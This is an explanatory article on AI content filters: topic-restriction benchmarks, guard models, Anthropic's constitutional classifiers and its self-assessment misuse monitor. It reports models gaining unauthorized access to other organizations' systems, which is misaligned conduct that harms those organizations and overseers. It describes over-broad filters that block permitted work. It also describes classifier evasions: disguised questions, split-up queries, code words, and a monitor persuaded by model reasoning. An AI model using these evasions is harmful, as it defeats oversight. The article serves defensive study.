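Fine-tuning blocked almost all tasks of the kinds in its training data but only half of the tasks of new kinds. A harm list has the same weakness, even though the operator's goal here was to permit only a small set of tasks. Fine-tuning worked better when the examples it was trained to reject were more varied. Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the model's internal representation of unwanted requests, generalized best here. But it often "refuses" by producing gibberish, so a bank would need to replace the output with a proper message.

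Newer models follow a system prompt much better than older ones. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave models the instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper. They asked each assistant suitable questions and 3,351 off-topic exam questions. They also used a language model to disguise the exam questions as requests that suited the assistant's job.

| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised ones refused |
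| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best 2025 models could keep to a subject reasonably well without a separate filter, and current ones may do better. A reminder can help weaker models. When Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each question telling Llama to focus on its system prompt, it refused 85.4% of the disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of the suitable ones.

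### A limit that no prompt can raise

None of these methods guarantees that a cleverer prompt won't work. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a limited guarantee by checking replies with a small "guide" model trained only on text about the permitted subject. Let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model gives reply y to prompt x, and G(y) the probability that the guide assigns to the same reply without seeing the prompt. For a reply of N tokens, the system accepts y only if

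log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

where the operator chooses k. If the system rejects the reply, it can try again, up to T times in total. The probability that it outputs y is then at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y)

This limit holds for every prompt. The system accepts y only when L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the probability of getting y on any one try can't exceed that value. An attacker who rewords the prompt can change L(y|x) but not G(y).

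Suppose a reply has 20 tokens, k is 5 and the system tries once. If the reply is off topic and the guide gives its tokens an average probability of 1/256, G(y) is 2⁻¹⁶⁰. The limit is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁶⁰, or 2⁻⁶⁰, which is about one in a billion billion. For an on-topic reply with an average token probability of 1/8, the limit is 2⁴⁰. Since no probability exceeds 1, the limit has no effect on that reply.

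In a test on medical questions, the threshold that best separated medical answers from off-topic ones rejected 99% of the off-topic answers and 1% of the medical ones. A stronger guarantee requires more false refusals. Emde and colleagues had to reject about 15% of medical answers to ensure that no prompt could produce any particular answer in the off-topic test set with a probability above 1 in 100,000. This guarantee applies to each answer separately, and the number of possible off-topic answers is enormous, so it doesn't limit the total chance of getting one of them.

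Because the guide doesn't take the question as input, it can also approve a bad answer. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. They expect that the method can keep a model off other subjects but probably can't make it behave well on the permitted one.

### Harm within the permitted subject

GovTech tested its filter on harmful prompts, which it wasn't built to detect, by pairing each with a random system prompt.

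| Harmful prompts from | Caught by cross-encoder | Caught by bi-encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 83% | 99% |
| TrustLLM | 78% | 97% |
| A collection of localized harmful content | 74% | 86% |
| JailbreakBench | 68% | 82% |

These are good results for a filter trained without a list of harms. A narrow assistant can evidently block many harmful requests just because they are off topic. But when requests and assistants are paired at random, a harmful request is nearly always unrelated to the assistant's job. The test would pair a question about bombs with a healthcare bot, but would seldom pair a question about hiding income with a bank's assistant.

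The customer who wants to hide freelance income uses the same words as an honest customer who asks whether freelance income must appear on the application, so a subject boundary treats them alike. The bank could narrow the boundary by offering only listed actions with fixed replies, much as allowlisting lets a computer run only approved programs. Both customers would then get the standard page on reduced payments, which is harmless but may not answer the honest customer's question. If the assistant writes its own replies, the bank also needs some way to recognize fraud.

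Ordinary guard models are a poor substitute for a list of risks written by people who know the business. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four guard models at Bloomberg on requests from staff who were trying to make financial AI systems misbehave. The paper's list of risks has separate categories for irrelevance and for financial misconduct, such as market manipulation and bribery. The table shows each guard model's results with the financial categories added to its instructions. The false positives come from 649 normal business queries.

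| Guard model | Misconduct caught | Irrelevant requests caught | Normal queries flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 19% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 43% | 9% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 56% | 16% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 55% | 7% | 32.8% |

AEGIS, which is based on Llama Guard, did best of the four guard models but still missed almost half of the misconduct. None of them caught a question about how to omit a company's failure to meet environmental and social standards from a quarterly disclosure. They also caught few irrelevant requests, so a harm list and a subject boundary cover different problems. Newer guard models that reason about a written policy may do better on misconduct, but someone still has to describe the misconduct in the policy.

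### Customers turned away

Customers are most likely to be wrongly refused when their needs lie just outside the obvious subject. A widow might ask a bank's assistant how probate affects a joint account, which is partly a legal question. Lei and colleagues kept a suitable question only if three annotators all agreed it was on topic, so their 99% acceptance rates probably don't apply to requests like this one.

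A permitted question can also be hard to recognize from its wording alone. A customer who has just asked about a 20-year mortgage may write "and over ten?", which doesn't name a subject. GovTech's filter compares a single user prompt with the system prompt, and Chua and colleagues left longer conversations to future work. Including earlier messages would help, but it could also let an attacker use those messages to make later off-topic requests more likely to pass. After Lei and colleagues got a Llama-based HR assistant to answer one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for further disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%.

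Some models also work less well in languages other than English. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 27% of suitable questions in English, and for Hindi, Lei and colleagues report 33% in one table and 51% in another. With the reminder that had helped Llama, Mistral refused 81% of the Hindi questions. Llama 3.3 refused fewer than 3% of them without the reminder and about 8% with it, so the problem depends heavily on the model. An operator has to test each language separately, and GovTech's experiments were mostly in English.

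An operator can soften these errors with a reply that explains what the assistant covers and offers to connect the user with a person. With GovTech's design, the operator can also add a missing need to the system prompt once staff notice it. But how much a refusal hurts the user depends on the service. Someone who wants a poem can go to another chatbot, while someone with an unusual question about a government benefit may have nowhere else to ask.

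## Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5: blocking a whole field, then narrowing the block

A bank can limit its assistant to banking, but Anthropic sells Claude as an assistant for almost everything. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked one field instead, using filters that sent nearly every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic narrowed the block in August, and in October it described a second check that works quite differently.

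### How a constitutional classifier learns

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules on what content is forbidden and what is permitted. In the paper's chemical weapons example, forbidden content includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

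A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The developers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known jailbreak techniques. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they mix in a large pool of ordinary harmless text. Finally, they fine-tune two classifiers on the data, one for requests and one for replies.

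The reply classifier has to work while the main model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the chance that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. Training begins with the estimate in the first formula and gradually shifts to the one in the second:

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

pₜ = the largest of σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ)

Here zₜ is the classifier's raw score after token t, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The second formula matches how the classifier is used. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the system stops the reply at the second token, regardless of the later 0.2. Training on the maximum therefore penalizes the classifier for a brief false alarm in a harmless reply.

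Like HaloGuard's benign look-alikes, the permitted categories teach the classifier where each harm ends. They don't set a default for unfamiliar requests, so naming them doesn't make the system model acceptable behavior.

### From 44% refusals to 0.05%

The first version, which Sharma and colleagues designed mainly to resist attack, was far too strict for ordinary use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They then offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would extract detailed answers to nearly all of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

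For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the permitted side of the constitution, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more.

| System | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
| --- | --- |
| 2025 prototype, all four kinds of weapon | about 44% refused |
| Improved version, all four kinds | about 1.74% false positives |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
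| 2026 successor | 0.05% flagged |

The chemical-weapons version added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. On a sample of prompts from the earlier contest, the improved method let fewer attacks through than the prototype, so describing harmless use more fully did not obviously weaken the filter. The comparison somewhat favors the improved method, because the testers had aimed their attacks at the prototype.

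Sharma and colleagues also tried 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The protected model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. This is strong evidence that the filter can recognize a known harm when the jailbreak technique is new. But every attempt targeted one of ten chemical-weapons questions, so the test didn't cover unforeseen harms.

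In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two ways around the old design. An attacker could split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, such as functions in a program, and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also agree on code words with the model, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looked innocent by itself. They therefore built a classifier that reads the reply together with the request. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old design. That is about half the rate, though the new figure is based on only 2 vulnerabilities.

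The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run, so Cunningham and colleagues put a lighter one in front of it. In one version, the lighter classifier used a third as much compute as the new one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Together they used 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the new classifier on everything. The first stage can produce many false positives because its flags only lead to a closer look.

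In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model computes anyway. A single odd word can make a probe's raw score jump, so training averages the score over the last M tokens:

average score at token t = (1/M) Σ zₜ₋ₖ, for k from 0 to M − 1

With M set to 4, raw scores of −4, −4, 5 and −4 average −1.75, so one alarming word doesn't push the result above 0.

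This version used about 1/40 of the compute of the classifier that reads both sides, and roughly 1/27 of the compute of the researchers' copy of the 2025 design. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak. The 0.05% flag rate comes from running it on real traffic without acting on its flags. That rate is 500 flags per million requests, so if 100 requests in a million were harmful, at most one flag in five would be correct.

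### The safety margin

Fable 5's first filters were much broader than this. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic didn't yet have a filter precise enough to separate weapons development from ordinary biology. Waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic launched the model on June 9 with almost all biology queries blocked.

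The hardest requests to judge are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A weapons developer can describe such work in the same terms as a drug developer.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the company's response, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe pass. For Fable 5, the company made this margin much larger than for any earlier model.

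Suppose a biology classifier gives 0.15 to the pupil's question about enzymes and starch, 0.4 to a question about growing a virus for a vaccine, and 0.95 to an open request for help with a weapon. A threshold of 0.5 stops only the weapon request, while a threshold of 0.1 stops all three. If an attacker disguises the weapon request and brings its score down to 0.35, it gets past the 0.5 threshold but not the 0.1 threshold. The margin therefore gives some protection against jailbreaks, but it also blocks the pupil's and the vaccine researcher's questions.

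Within biology, the launch filter worked much like an acceptable-region model because it blocked anything that didn't look clearly safe. But it used a score learned partly from harmful examples, and the wide margin applied only to the guarded fields. The filter would have let the fraudulent parking messages through because they have nothing to do with biology.

### A list for cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should and shouldn't stop, in four tiers.

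| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
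| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing malware, teaching | Allow |

This is far more specific than a category such as "cybercrime", but for some entries, the wording of a request isn't enough to determine its tier. Anthropic writes that whether work in the second tier is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorization. Whether finding a flaw counts as high-risk also depends on what other widely available models can find, so the same request could move down a tier when a competitor releases a better model.

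The list also excludes some activities from the cyber classifiers' scope, such as fraud and scams that involve no malware, so the classifiers wouldn't be expected to catch the parking messages either. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which are which.

The cyber filter needed repair almost immediately. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its filters and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on July 1. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which the filter blocks as a precaution.

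The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, and variants might get past the classifier more often. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Broader attack signatures in network security similarly flagged more harmless traffic.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

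When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, another model usually answers it. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. For the pupil this is a minor nuisance, because Opus 5 can surely explain how enzymes break down starch.

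Falling back to a weaker model protects only against harms that need the stronger model's abilities. It makes sense for weapons research, where Anthropic judges that Opus 5 can't help an attacker as much. It would do little against the parking messages, since any recent model can write twenty friendly notes to customers. Only the weaker model's own filters and training would protect against those.

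The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Software that uses Claude through Anthropic's API gets no fallback answer unless its developer has set one up. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests that its filters stop before the model has replied. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters.

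### What the launch filters blocked

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test posted anonymously on a site called seconds0, gives a rough idea of how broad the biology block was at launch. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from the MMLU exam and put them to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Opus 4.8, run the same way, answered all 120.

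| Subject | Questions blocked |
| --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% means little, because the tester chose half the subjects for being in or near biology. The samples are also small. A filter that blocked 20% of computer security questions would have about a 4% chance of blocking none of 15. The tester ran each question once, and Claude Code may have added text that affected the classifiers.

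Anthropic had intended to block nearly all biology, so the chemistry results are better evidence of imprecision than the biology result, which the tester calls a misfire. One blocked chemistry question was how many phases can be in equilibrium in a mixture of three components. Blocking that question is hard to explain as caution about bioweapons.

How the filter blocked questions mattered to developers, as well as how often. In this test, a blocked question returned an error message instead of an answer from a weaker model. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job shared by several AI agents, even if only one of them had touched on biology.

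AI researchers had a different complaint, about Fable 5's safeguards against "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train the largest language models. A forum post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, describes outrage that Anthropic was withholding the model's newest abilities from AI research in particular. The post acknowledges that the official target was narrower, but argues that the border between frontier development and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry. Its title calls the safeguards silent, but Anthropic's later help page lists them among the checks that visibly switch models.

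### The August rewrite

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then used it to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

Fable 5 could now help many more people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. The starch question should normally pass the filter. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic didn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

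Raising the threshold alone would also have cut false refusals. But with the invented scores from before, a threshold of 0.38 would let through both the starch question (0.15) and the disguised weapon request (0.35). Retraining can avoid this. If the new examples lower the starch question's score to 0.03 and leave the disguised request at 0.35, a threshold of 0.1 allows the question and blocks the request.

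Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes benign queries from dual-use ones, which would be the second kind of change. But the announcement gives no miss rate from before or after the rewrite, and says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rewrite also let more harmful content through. They also can't convert the 85% into a share of sessions, because the announcement doesn't give the number of fallbacks. According to the help page, biology was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September, but the page gives no figures.

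Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers a little indirect evidence on missed harms. It describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model (Mythos 5 is Fable 5's less restricted counterpart), and it concerned illicit distillation, or copying a model's abilities by training another on its output. The lack of other such cases is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic selected the most notable cases, Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period, and the company can't describe misuse it didn't detect.

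A filter's constitution has no effect when the filter is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes conversations where this happened. Sharma and colleagues encountered a much smaller fault of this kind in 2025, when an error in their setup let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply.

### Claude assesses its own conversations

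In October, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) described a check that Anthropic had been running since June. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

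Claude has just processed the whole conversation and the results are still in memory, so the assessment only requires processing the instruction and generating a few tokens. A Chinese-language summary of the work, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at under 2%. The user never sees the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

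To train Claude for this, Anthropic first had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and write example assessments for Claude to imitate, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Anthropic then rewarded Claude for using the right format, for correctly identifying violations, their categories and refusals, and for giving priorities close to the stronger model's.

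On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harm that both models overlook doesn't count as a miss, and the true recall could be lower. Larger models do better at the task. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, recall was about 16% for the smallest and 96% for the largest, also at a 1% false positive rate.

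Anthropic also tried leaving all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the classifier's training data. Recall on the missing category barely fell, and for fraud it stayed between 80% and 90% or higher. This is more encouraging than the result for Islam and Surdeanu's small classifier, whose recall on copyright dropped to about 45%. As in that experiment, though, the underlying model had surely been trained on text about the missing categories, so neither was as new to it as a parking fraud that appeared last week would be.

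The misuse the check found in practice is more persuasive than the percentages. Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 describes one customer who accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the check led the company to a group using Claude Code to automate a scam in which fraudsters win a victim's trust before taking their money. Child abuse and fraud are on nearly every harm list, so at least some of what the older filters missed was well-known harm.

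A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking rare harms, but Anthropic uses the assessments to choose which accounts to review. Each night, the system groups the flags by organization and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. Suppose a harmless account has 20 conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The chance of three or more flags in a day is about 0.1%. An account with 20 harmful conversations would collect about 16 flags at 78% recall. In practice, false flags aren't independent, since a toxicologist may trigger them all day, but an unnecessary review does much less harm to that person than a block.

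Anthropic can also add a note to the assessment instruction, for example that a tester has permission to look for flaws in a particular open-source system. The note supplies information about authorization that the text of a request lacks, so Claude allows work on that system and still flags attacks on other systems.

### Asking the model that was fooled

O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that the judge is the same model that has just cooperated with the user. A small separate classifier may understand less, but it hasn't already accepted the attacker's framing. If someone has convinced Claude that a weapons question is research for a novel, Claude may assess the conversation the same way.

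Anthropic's test gives this objection some support. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment only reduced attackers' success rate from 79% to 54% when used as a live filter. The article attributes this to attackers seeing when a prompt is blocked and rewording it until it works. They get no such signal when the assessments stay in the background. That is probably part of the reason, but the result would look much the same if many prompts fooled Claude both when it answered and when it assessed itself.

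noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes a related problem in monitoring Claude's own actions, in cases where Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A monitor flagged 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, apparently because the reasoning persuaded it. These weren't requests from malicious users, so the percentages don't carry over to filtering such requests. But the main argument for self-assessment is that Claude has the full context, and here the extra context made the monitor far worse.

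Claude also learned self-assessment from a stronger model, so it probably shares that model's blind spots. A future model that gave users deceptive replies could also give deceptive assessments. O'Shei expects companies to keep separate controls alongside self-assessment, as Anthropic does. The separate classifiers can stop a reply while it is being generated, and the assessments can catch patterns the classifiers missed.

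### Late 2026

Misuse spread over many requests is especially hard to detect when business customers don't allow Anthropic to keep their data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that a service for these customers entered public beta in late November. It looks for misuse across requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

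For specialists, Anthropic was relying more on checking who they were. Life scientists could apply to a verification program for access to several Claude models with more permissive biology filters, and security professionals could apply to a similar program for Opus. These programs address the question the cyber list left open, although unaffiliated researchers may struggle to qualify.

The filters remained broad for everyone else. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and its update, Fable 5.1, calls the blocking safeguards "intentionally broad" and says the company is working to make them more precise. It advises against using either model for professional biology research or drug development and tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity work.
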